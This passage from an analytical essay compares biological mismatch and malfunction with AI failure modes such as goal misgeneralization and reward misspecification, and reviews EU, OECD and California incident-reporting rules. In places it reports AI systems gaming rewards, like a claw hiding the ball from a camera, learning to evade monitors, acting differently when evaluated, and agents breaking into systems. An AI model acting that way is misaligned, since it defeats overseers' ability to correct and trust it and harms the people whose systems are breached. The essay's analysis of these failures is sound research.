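| Malfunction | restore or replace the damaged part | a sound copy exists | finding the part | nothing had broken, so the same behaviour returns |
| Mismatch | change the conditions of use | someone controls those conditions | fewer uses and customers | the conditions drift again |
| Mismatch | widen the training | developers can recreate the new conditions and score them correctly | finding the right cases | too few cases separate the right goal from the wrong one |
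| Reward misspecification | correct the training signal | someone can tell good results from bad | slower scoring, then retraining | the system misbehaves where the new scoring cannot see |
| Capability misgeneralization | more practice or a more able model | the system already has the right goal | computing time | the system gets better at pursuing a wrong goal |

Malfunction is the easiest of these to check. An engineer can compare the deployed parameters with the saved copy and restore the copy if they differ. If they match, reinstalling the system won't change its behaviour, and the company may wrongly believe for weeks that it has fixed the problem.

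Lloyd and colleagues accept that a mismatch may be resolved if the organism adjusts its behaviour, the population evolves or the environment changes again. Many island birds cannot learn to fear the mammals that people have introduced, so conservationists have to remove the mammals or breed more fearful birds. Adding white lines to solar panels also changes the environment, by making the panels less attractive to mayflies. A developer can likewise restrict the coding assistant to software with complete, current tests, or train it on software like its customers' own. The restriction works immediately and leaves the system as it is, but the company loses customers and has to keep checking that the remaining ones maintain their tests.

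Reward misspecification needs a different correction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that was rewarded for grasping a ball with a claw by people watching through a camera. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. Training it with more balls in more rooms would only have taught it to use the trick in more settings, but a second camera might have exposed it.

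Ngo and colleagues point out that correcting the signal by punishing misconduct can teach a system which misbehaviour goes unnoticed, because the system is penalized only when it is caught. They cite an experiment in which digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and evolve, came to recognize when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and then resumed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem in language models. It reports that early attempts to train away behaviour that evades oversight have reduced it without eliminating it, and that penalties can lead models to evade the monitor instead of behaving better.

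Applying the remedy for a mismatch without checking the signal can make things worse. Suppose the company retrains its coding assistant on 100 customer jobs, still scoring it by tests passed, and 20 of those jobs have an outdated test that demands the wrong result. An assistant that writes correct programs passes on 80 jobs, while one that writes whatever the tests require passes on all 100. Retraining would therefore favour writing to the tests over writing correct programs, whereas the original exercises rewarded both equally.

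### When more ability does harm

Ngo and colleagues argue that it is important to distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization because the usual remedy for capability misgeneralization can make goal misgeneralization worse. They consider a system that plans with two learned models. The transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the state of the world from the previous state and action. The reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts the reward for that state. A better transition model makes the system's plans more likely to succeed, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the system better at reaching the wrong outcome.

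In an invented case, a delivery robot trains in buildings where every parcel goes to the front desk, so its reward model gives high scores for reaching the front desk. It then moves to a hospital where vaccines belong in a refrigerator upstairs. With a poor map, it takes 60 of 100 boxes to the desk, where they spoil, and gets stuck in corridors with the other 40, which staff carry upstairs. With a better map, it takes 95 boxes to the desk, so 35 more spoil.

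The argument is sound for a planner of this kind, but Ngo and colleagues claim only that better prediction "could" increase goal misgeneralization, and offer no experiment. The nearest evidence comes from Shah and colleagues' study, in which an agent lost far more points by following a misleading partner than by getting stuck. This shows that pursuing the wrong goal competently can do more harm than incompetence, but not that making a given system more capable makes its failures worse. Many systems are also a single network, so training that improves prediction may change the goal too. And a more capable coding assistant might notice that a test is out of date, though that helps only if it is trying to write what the customer needs.

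A developer should therefore find out which kind of misgeneralization it faces before it upgrades the model. If the assistant fails because it doesn't know a programming language, a more capable model is the obvious remedy. If it fails by passing bad tests, a more capable model may pass harder ones, and the customer may take longer to notice the failure.

### How much variety is enough?

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by widening the training, moving the coin in only 2 percent of the levels, but later experiments suggest that the necessary share varies a good deal.

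In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse on three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and there were usually more chests than keys. A small share of the training mazes separated the intended goal from its substitute, for example by putting the cheese somewhere other than the corner. The researchers varied this share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the mouse on mazes that separated the two goals.

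With ordinary training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless at least about 10 percent of the mazes separated the two goals. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough, and much longer training made the mouse only slightly more robust. If the threshold can differ tenfold between games this similar, neither 2 percent nor 10 percent is a safe rule for a language model.

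A small share of separating levels can fail to correct a substitute goal. Suppose the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is away from the corner in 10 of 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores 990 out of 1,000. Training rarely finds the perfect system, and if it stops within 1 percent of the best possible average, it may stop at this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, a system that pursues the substitute goal everywhere can count as good enough.

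Their proposed remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible result on a level and the result the system gets:

$G(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \ell) - V(\pi, \ell)$

Here $\pi$ is the system's way of acting, $\ell$ is a level, and $V$ is the average reward. Like the corrected measure for the water fleas, regret compares alternatives in the same surroundings. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in 990 mazes and 1 in the other ten. A trainer that selects mazes with high regret will give it those ten repeatedly until it learns to find the cheese. A trainer that selects mazes with low scores could instead choose one where walls enclose the cheese, because every mouse scores zero there. Regret in that maze is also zero, so a trainer that uses regret skips it.

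Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a system that comes close to minimizing its worst regret comes equally close to the best possible result on any mixture of the same levels. Real training methods only approximately minimize worst regret, and the researchers tried two. One stores the levels where regret seems highest and trains on those. The other also makes small random changes to the stored levels.

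In the corner game, both methods taught the mouse to find the cheese when only 1 percent of the mazes separated the goals, while random selection needed 10 percent. When the level-editing method could calculate the best possible score exactly, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of separating mazes the researchers tried. When its edits could create separating mazes, it succeeded even if the original mixture contained none.

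The method did worse than random selection in the key game when it had to estimate the best possible score from the best result so far. A mouse seldom gets a high score by luck in a maze with many keys and few chests, so the estimates were too low and the method overlooked the mazes that the mouse most needed. Researchers can calculate the best possible score exactly in a small maze, but no one can calculate the best possible answer to most customers' requests, so the result with estimates is probably the better guide to practice.

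Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that developers can train on separating situations once they find them, and that the reward is reliable in those situations. Developers do not need to know the wrong goal in advance, which is an advantage. But the second assumption is hard to meet for the coding assistant. The situations that separate correct programs from programs that pass tests are those in which the tests are wrong, so someone would have to judge the programs some other way.

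If developers cannot create such situations before release, the system might recognize that it is somewhere unfamiliar and ask an expert. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work on this approach, in which the system is penalized for each question. This should work better for a robot in a strange building than for an assistant reading an outdated test, because an outdated test looks like any other.

### Mismatches that stay

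Some mismatches last because protecting the trait is easier than replacing it. The enzyme RuBisCO sometimes takes up oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, so the plant spends energy recycling the product and loses some of the carbon it had captured. Natural selection has still not removed this flaw, even though oxygen began to accumulate in the air more than two billion years ago.

Several lineages have instead changed the enzyme's surroundings. Cyanobacteria enclose it in tiny protein shells and concentrate carbon dioxide inside them. Maize and sugar cane capture carbon dioxide in the outer cells of the leaf and release it in inner cells, where RuBisCO works with little competition from oxygen. This takes extra energy, and plants without the arrangement often do better in cool or shady places.

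A developer can manage an AI system in a similar way. It can leave the coding assistant's habit unchanged and add a program that rejects outdated tests, or require a person to approve any change to a customer's accounts. The instructions and software in OpenAI's commercial products are the same kind of protection. They seem to make its agents less likely to break into systems, but they don't change the underlying model.

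Protection has to be present wherever the system runs. A maize seed inherits the protective arrangement along with the enzyme, but a customer can install the assistant without the checks. RuBisCO's long history shows only that a managed mismatch can last, because natural selection had to work with the enzyme it had, whereas a developer can train a new system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews measures such as looking up facts in an external database, training on difficult inputs and testing a system in a restricted setting, and concludes that none can yet ensure the reliability that critical uses require.

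### What official texts mean by "malfunction"

A developer that has found a mismatch may also have to report it, and officials use "malfunction" much more loosely than biologists do. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

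The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a malfunction as any function "not performing as intended", or a failure to reach the performance that the provider has documented. The definition depends on what the designers intended, so the coding assistant malfunctions when it corrupts a customer's accounts, even if every component works. The Commission also advises against a strict distinction between incidents and malfunctions, and its examples of the two include misclassifications and unexpected behaviour.

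The other conditions are harder for the coding assistant to meet. The guidance concerns providers of high-risk systems, and the areas listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, such as biometrics, education and law enforcement, do not include ordinary business software. The harm to property must also be serious, and Bastians and Herbosch note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude the accounts. The guidance also excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use, so a company could blame the customer's outdated tests, although it could hardly claim that they were unforeseeable. All of this could change, since the guidance is a draft and the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

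The definition of an AI incident in *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), avoids most of these difficulties. It covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. Use alone is enough, so nobody has to decide whether the system malfunctioned. The harms include those to property and communities, and they need not be serious, because the OECD defines serious incidents separately.

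The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not set reporting rules. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Loss of control becomes more likely if systems have goals that conflict with what developers, users or society want. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal therefore counts as a malfunction in this scheme, although a biologist would be least inclined to class it that way.

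| Text | System harmfully does what training rewarded, against its designers' wishes | System harmfully does what its designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission's draft reads it | a malfunction; reportable if the system is high-risk and the harm serious | unclear, because the Act does not define "incident" |
| OECD definition of an AI incident | included | included |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | malfunction | malicious use or systemic risk, depending on the case |

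The right-hand column covers cases such as a companion app whose developer wants lonely users to keep talking to it and whose users become lonelier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses such apps under systemic risks. It is hard to call this case a malfunction under the Commission's reading, and it also does not fit the Commission's description of an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance.

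The Commission's guidance also affects the choice of remedy. Before informing the authorities, a provider of a high-risk system must not alter it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The guidance mentions software updates and overwritten training data as changes to consider. Retraining the system overnight, the natural reaction to a mismatch, could destroy the version that investigators need to test under the old and new conditions. A company can avoid this by keeping an untouched copy, and can protect customers in the meantime by restricting what the system does.

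### Failures that nobody has to report

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch explain that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems that have a specific purpose, then used it for general-purpose models without adapting it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only part of the definition that could plausibly have applied was "serious harm to property", and the damage was not physical. The Commission tries to close this gap in its guidelines by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not an earlier one in May 2026, when its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

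Unintended behaviour that has not yet done measurable harm is even easier to miss. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* covers a case in which nothing was stolen and nobody had shown measurable harm. The code of practice OpenAI has signed sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW observes that a model that behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences "has no obvious reporting clock". A mismatch may well first appear this way, as a habit that doesn't suit its conditions but by luck has not yet done harm.

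California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, has a similar gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm to have occurred already. For a qualifying incident, a developer must report the date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. Another company could not tell from this whether its own system had learned the same habit, and the state has no authority to pass the reports on to other developers.

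The Institute proposes that developers report certain observable events whether or not they cause harm, including any case where a model gets around its developer's controls. Developers would also report near misses they consider important and preserve the evidence for five years. The Institute prefers observable events because a developer cannot judge with confidence whether an incident has increased catastrophic risk. The cause of a failure is hard to judge for the same reason. Under this rule, a developer could report an agent's escape on the day it noticed, then use the preserved records to find out whether the cause was damage, a bad reward or an unfamiliar environment.

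## Whether mismatch is a third class

An engineer who learns from the records that an AI system was in an unfamiliar environment when it failed has found a cause of the failure. Whether such failures form a third class, distinct from both working as intended and malfunctioning, is a separate question. Philosophers of medicine have debated the medical version of this question since the 1990s, because the answer determines whether people can be ill when every part of them does what selection shaped it to do.

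### Illness with nothing broken

People with generalized anxiety disorder worry constantly, far more than their circumstances justify. People who experienced severe stress in the womb or in early childhood are more prone to anxiety disorders as adults, and some researchers suspect that this is an adaptation. Anxious people watch for threats, so a child who starts life among dangers may do better as an anxious adult if the dangers last. In an adult whose life is safe, the anxiety would be a developmental mismatch, like a water flea's armour in a pool without predators.

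Garson's *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View* uses this hypothesis about anxiety against Wakefield's definition of disorder as harmful dysfunction. Under that definition, a person has a disorder only if some internal mechanism fails to perform its function and the person's culture regards the result as harmful. Garson argues only that the hypothesis is plausible and therefore possible, whereas Wakefield's definition makes a disorder without dysfunction impossible.

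Earlier critics had made a similar argument from evolutionary mismatch. One hypothesis about depression is that low mood once led the losers of fights over food or mates to withdraw before they were killed. Critics of this hypothesis reply that it does not explain many of the bodily symptoms of depression. Garson points out that the failure of one such hypothesis does not discredit the others. One possible case is enough for his argument, but only if we judge that a condition with this origin would still be a disorder. Garson thinks that if anything is a disorder, chronic anxiety is.

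Wakefield has a reason to deny that mismatch alone is enough for a disorder. In *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, Wakefield (2014) explains that requiring a dysfunction separates mental disorder from normal suffering, which gives critics grounds to object when psychiatrists diagnose too freely. If mismatch were enough, much ordinary unhappiness in modern life might qualify as illness.

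Wakefield can answer Garson in two ways, and an example from the psychologists John Richters and Stephen Hinshaw illustrates both. A boy becomes aggressive in an abusive home, where aggression is useful to him, and remains aggressive after he moves to a kind one. Wakefield could say that the boy has no dysfunction and therefore no disorder. In his reply to Garson, *Does Developmental Plasticity Pose a Challenge to the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis?* (2021), he predicts that if people learn that a supposed disorder involves no dysfunction, "there will be a tendency to reclassify the condition as a nondisorder". He has used the example of fever, which medical researchers stopped calling a disorder once they understood its use. Garson objects that fever is beneficial, so it isn't a mismatch, and that researchers who favour mismatch explanations of psychiatric conditions go on calling them disorders.

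Wakefield and his colleagues also have some experimental evidence, from graduate students in mental health who read descriptions of teenagers with the same symptoms of conduct disorder. The students tended to say that the teenager had a disorder when nothing in the story made his behaviour useful, but not when it was a useful response to abuse or gangs. As Garson notes, neither story described a mismatch. A better test would add a teenager whose aggression used to protect him and no longer does.

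Even that result might not settle the matter. Fagerberg (2023), in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, points out that Wakefield can explain away contrary answers by saying the speakers must believe something has gone wrong inside the person. The experimenters would have to tell the students that nothing had gone wrong, and some students might not believe it.

Wakefield's other answer is that the boy does have a dysfunction. Perhaps the mechanism that shapes personality exists to sample the wider world, and ancestral families were reasonably kind, so extreme abuse at home sets the mechanism wrongly by accident. Garson replies that this judges the mechanism by a distant effect, preparing the child for later life, although Wakefield elsewhere prefers the most proximal function. A defender of Wakefield could say that the problem is the input, because the mechanism sampled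 the wrong place. But if ancestral families were seldom dangerous, selection had little chance to produce a mechanism that ignores danger at home. A mechanism that responds to whatever threat reaches the child is then doing what it was selected to do, and the abuse is a misleading cue.

Fagerberg, whose domino theory is meant to describe a natural kind, is less concerned with how people use the word "disorder". The theory defines a disease as a malfunction that causes other parts to malfunction or leaves them mismatched to the rest of the body. A single dead cell has no such effect, so it is a malfunction but not a disease. A mismatch between a person and the outside world is not necessarily a disease, though it can cause one. The anxious adult would have a disease only if some part had failed and disrupted others.

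### Four ways of going wrong

Garson, Wakefield and Fagerberg all judge the parts of the body by what past selection favoured. In *Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017), John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths add a second standard. They argue that biology recognizes two sources of norms, which together produce four ways things can go wrong for an organism. Veit (2021), in *Biological normativity*, identifies the sources as evolutionary history and fitness, and sets out Matthewson and Griffiths's examples.

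| Way of going wrong | Example in other species | Human example | Source of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism failure | mice with faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, become obese | a failing organ | past selection |
| Abnormal environment | male glow-worms cannot find mates among artificial lights | carbon monoxide poisoning | past selection |
| Inhospitable environment | a monkey flower in a harsh place flowers early and makes few seeds | an embryo develops badly when food is scarce | fitness |
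| Heuristic failure | a water flea grows armour and meets few predators | children of the Dutch famine develop diabetes and heart disease | fitness |

The monkey flower is in an environment its species has often met, and flowering early is the best it can do. The plant has no defect, but it still does worse than one in better conditions. In a heuristic failure, the organism responds reasonably to the evidence it has, but the response turns out not to suit its circumstances. For example, a person who grows up in a cold climate develops fewer sweat glands and may suffer after moving somewhere hot.

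Mismatch falls under more than one row. An evolutionary mismatch is an abnormal environment, while the simple developmental mismatch that Griffiths and Bourrat describe is a heuristic failure in a normal one. The rows also overlap, and Matthewson and Griffiths do not claim that the rows exclude one another or cover every case. The Dutch famine could go in the second row as well as the fourth, if in the past food seldom ran out and then returned so quickly.

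Matthewson and Griffiths say that a condition can be pathological only if a selected effect has failed, fitness has fallen, or both. This requirement is so weak that someone who eats slightly less than usual may meet it, so they suggest setting a minimum loss of fitness that can count. The philosopher Schwartz objects more fundamentally that something can go wrong *for* an organism without anything being wrong *with* it, and that only mechanism failure means something is wrong with the organism. Veit defends the broader scheme by arguing that biologists successfully use all four descriptions. That is a good reason to accept that the four are real, but it doesn't show that they are four kinds of the same thing. Schwartz's distinction is the one that matters to a repairer, because only cases in the first row have a part to mend.

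### Cause and condition

The case against treating mismatch as a third class starts from the difference between a cause and a state. A hospital could not sort its patients cleanly into fractures and falls, because many would belong in both groups. A fall can cause a fracture, but some people fall without breaking anything, and some break a bone without falling. On this objection, malfunction is a state, like a fracture, and mismatch is one possible cause of it.

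Type 2 diabetes is a good example because it develops slowly. Insulin is a hormone that lowers blood sugar, partly by signalling muscle and fat to take sugar up. In type 2 diabetes the tissues respond weakly to insulin, and at first the pancreas usually compensates by making more. In many patients the cells that make insulin eventually can't keep up, and years of high blood sugar can damage the kidneys, nerves and eyes.

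Griffiths and Bourrat describe two hypotheses about the origin of type 2 diabetes. In James Neel's "thrifty genotype", ancestral scarcity selected for a metabolism that stores energy efficiently. In the later "thrifty phenotype" of David Barker and his collaborators, hunger in the womb prepares the body to store energy. Suppose either hypothesis is true of some patient. At twenty she has a mismatch but no malfunction, because her metabolism stores energy efficiently, as it was selected or prepared to do. At sixty her insulin-making cells are failing, so she has a malfunction too. The mismatch helps explain the malfunction, so a doctor who had to choose one label would leave out either a cause of her illness or her current condition.

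Either source can also produce the same outcome. The mice with faulty leptin receptors are obese because a part is broken. A person who overeats to get enough protein from a low-protein diet, if that hypothesis is correct, becomes obese through a working appetite. Griffiths and Bourrat observe that textbooks of evolutionary medicine list mismatch among the "pathways to disease", and so treat it as an explanation of how people become ill.

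Signal failures are the best reply to this objection. When a mayfly lands on a solar panel, the mismatch has not broken any part of it. If "mismatch" named only a cause, the insect would have no condition, yet it is clearly in a bad state. Its response to polarized light still performs its proximal function but no longer brings the benefit for which selection kept it. That state excludes malfunction, because a part cannot perform its proximal function and fail to perform it at the same time. So for one part at one time, there are three possibilities: the part works and the benefit follows, the part works but a changed cue prevents the benefit, or the part fails.

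Fuel failures support the reply less well, because Garson has changed his mind about whether they are dysfunctions. In his chapter on Wakefield, he counts a part as dysfunctional only if the reason it cannot work lies within it, so a blindfolded person's eyes are not defective. Whether a fuel failure is a dysfunction therefore depends on which of his definitions one uses.

Wakefield raises a different difficulty in a caveat to his 2014 paper. He is unsure whether a dysfunction must always belong to a particular part, or whether one could arise in the whole organism from the interaction of normal parts. If it could, showing that every part works would no longer rule out a malfunction. For example, a building might have a heater set to come on below 20 degrees and a cooler set to come on above 18. Both machines work, but at 19 degrees both run and counteract each other, and it would be natural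 to call the system as a whole faulty.

We can tell such a fault from a mismatch by asking whether the parts also conflicted in the reference environment. If the building has always spent its afternoons at 19 degrees, its design was bad from the start. If its temperature used to jump from 15 to 25 when the sun came round, and trees now shade the windows, the shade has caused a new conflict. The maze-solving mouse may also be a case of mismatch, if it learned one tendency to head for the corner and another to turn towards cheese, and the two rarely competed in training. If Wakefield extended his caveat to conflicts with the outside world, the whole organism would need a function of its own, presumably survival and reproduction, and any healthy animal that died in a flood would count as having malfunctioned.

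Psychiatry offers another reason to diagnose parts separately. *Four Ways of Going "Right"* (Plutynski 2023) distinguishes four senses in which clinicians call a feature of mental illness functional. It may be an adaptation that still works, or one that worked in the evolutionary past but no longer does, which Plutynski calls a mismatch. It may have met a need earlier in the person's life, as when a neglected child misbehaves because nothing else gets attention. Or it may meet a need now but undermine the person's longer-term goals, as when someone makes excuses for an abusive spouse. Plutynski holds that one condition can be functional in some respects and dysfunctional in others, because it consists of several symptoms and habits. A therapist who asks what a habit was for can help the patient find a less harmful way to meet the same need, whatever the right label for the whole illness.

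### Two questions about a failed system

Philosophers of medicine distinguish the state of a part from the history of its surroundings. AI researchers distinguish kinds of failure by what training rewarded and what happened afterwards. Combining these distinctions is an inference from the two literatures. The simplest way to do it is to ask, for each failure, whether training rewarded the behaviour and whether the environment has changed since training.

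| | Environment as in training | Environment changed since training |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded the behaviour | reward misspecification: a claw held in front of the camera, so that it looks as if it has grasped the ball | goal misgeneralization: an assistant that passes outdated tests |
| Training did not reward the behaviour | plain defect: corrupted parameters | capability misgeneralization: an agent stuck because its view is upside down |

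This arrangement makes the coding assistant look like a third case. Its behaviour earned reward, so it does not belong with the corrupted parameters. That behaviour also produced correct programs in training, so it does not belong with the claw either. If mismatch were simply the upper right cell, it would be a class alongside the other three.

The agent with the upside-down view does not fit that conclusion. It got stuck, which was never rewarded. But its network is undamaged, and turning its view the right way up would presumably restore its skill. The parts that guide its movements may well be responding to patterns on the screen exactly as they did in training, when those patterns meant something else. In that case, capability misgeneralization can also be a signal failure, and the difference between the two right-hand cells depends on whether the system still seems to be pursuing something.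 Both cells fit the formula for mismatch.

OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face belong in both upper cells, because training had rewarded forbidden methods before the conditions changed. Asking whether the behaviour was already bad in training, by the measure people care about, would separate the two contributions, but the table omits this question.

The answer to the first question can depend on how one describes the behaviour. Running to the right earned the CoinRun agent reward, but running past coins never did, because in training it had no coin to run past. Describing the result instead of the disposition would move the agent from the upper row to the lower one. The answer to the second question is equally unclear for the agent that chopped down every tree, because it changed its own environment during training.

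The lower left cell combines models that are broken with models that never learned a skill. A model whose parameters were scrambled by a storage fault is broken in the way a damaged heart is. A model that never learned to count the letters in a word is better described as "unable" than "broken". The cell also includes Fagerberg's trivial sort of malfunction, since a fault in one parameter out of billions may change nothing that a user could notice. The lower right cell groups the assistant that overwrites a customer's file because of an unrewarded choice of file name with systems that have lost their competence, though the assistant has lost none.

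A changed environment can also cause a defect, as it can in diabetes, but in an AI system this happens only if the system keeps learning. Suppose a company retrains its coding assistant every week on customers' jobs, scoring it by their outdated tests. At first the assistant does what it always did, in worse conditions. After a year of writing to bad tests, it may have lost some of its ability to write correct programs, and good tests would not restore that ability. Whether this is a malfunction is debatable. If recent selection determines function, the retraining has given the assistant a new function that it performs well, whereas insulin-making cells don't acquire a new function when they fail.

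Mismatch therefore works better as a kind of cause than as a separate class. It can cause goal misgeneralization, capability misgeneralization and some defects, and it can make reward misspecification worse. Only the narrower idea of a signal failure describes a distinct state, that of a part in an environment. To say that a whole system has a signal failure, an investigator would have to show that no broken part or bad reward elsewhere in the system contributed to the faulty result.

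### Standards that people set

An organism's parts get their functions from its ancestry. A model's behaviour is also judged against what its developers wanted. One could argue that this rules out the comparison with biology, because any departure from their wishes would count as a malfunction.

Domestic animals are a useful test because people selected them deliberately. Breeders wanted border collies to herd sheep, and some of these dogs try to herd children. No owner would think the dog's herding instinct had broken down. The breeders' intentions explain why they preferred certain dogs, but the dogs' behaviour depends on which ones bred. A breeder who wants gentle dogs and keeps the puppies that lie still may end up with sickly ones, just as an AI developer can reward the wrong thing. So even when people select traits deliberately, an intact trait in new surroundings is still different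 from a broken one.

The analogy is weaker for Matthewson and Griffiths's second source of norms. A water flea that loses its bet has fewer offspring, which is bad for the flea by a standard that no observer chose. A deployed model has no counterpart to those offspring. When an AI medical assistant wrongly treats a user as a doctor and leaves out a warning, the heuristic has failed for the patient. It makes sense to say that something has gone wrong *for* a monkey flower, but saying this of an AI system has no obvious meaning unless such systems have interests of their own.

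People set some of the standards used in medicine. Critics of the selected-effects view point out that reading is too recent for natural selection to have shaped a part of the brain for it, yet doctors and teachers treat dyslexia as something wrong. Wakefield's definition of disorder also depends on whether the person's culture judges the condition harmful. In both cases people decide that an inability matters, but that decision does not settle what is biologically broken. Similarly, an AI developer can decide that an assistant's habit is unacceptable and still have to find out where the habit came from.

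Intentions can also change much faster than environments do. Suppose a law firm uses a model to summarize its correspondence, and the developer trained it to include the names of everyone mentioned. In March the firm decides that summaries must leave names out. The model now fails by the firm's standard, although it has no defect, the letters are of the same kind as before, and the reward matched what everyone wanted during training. A claim of mismatch has to use the same measure of success in both environments. Here the measure has changed, so the case is not a mismatch, even though an intact behaviour has stopped serving its users. If the firm recorded it as one, an investigator would look for a change in the letters.
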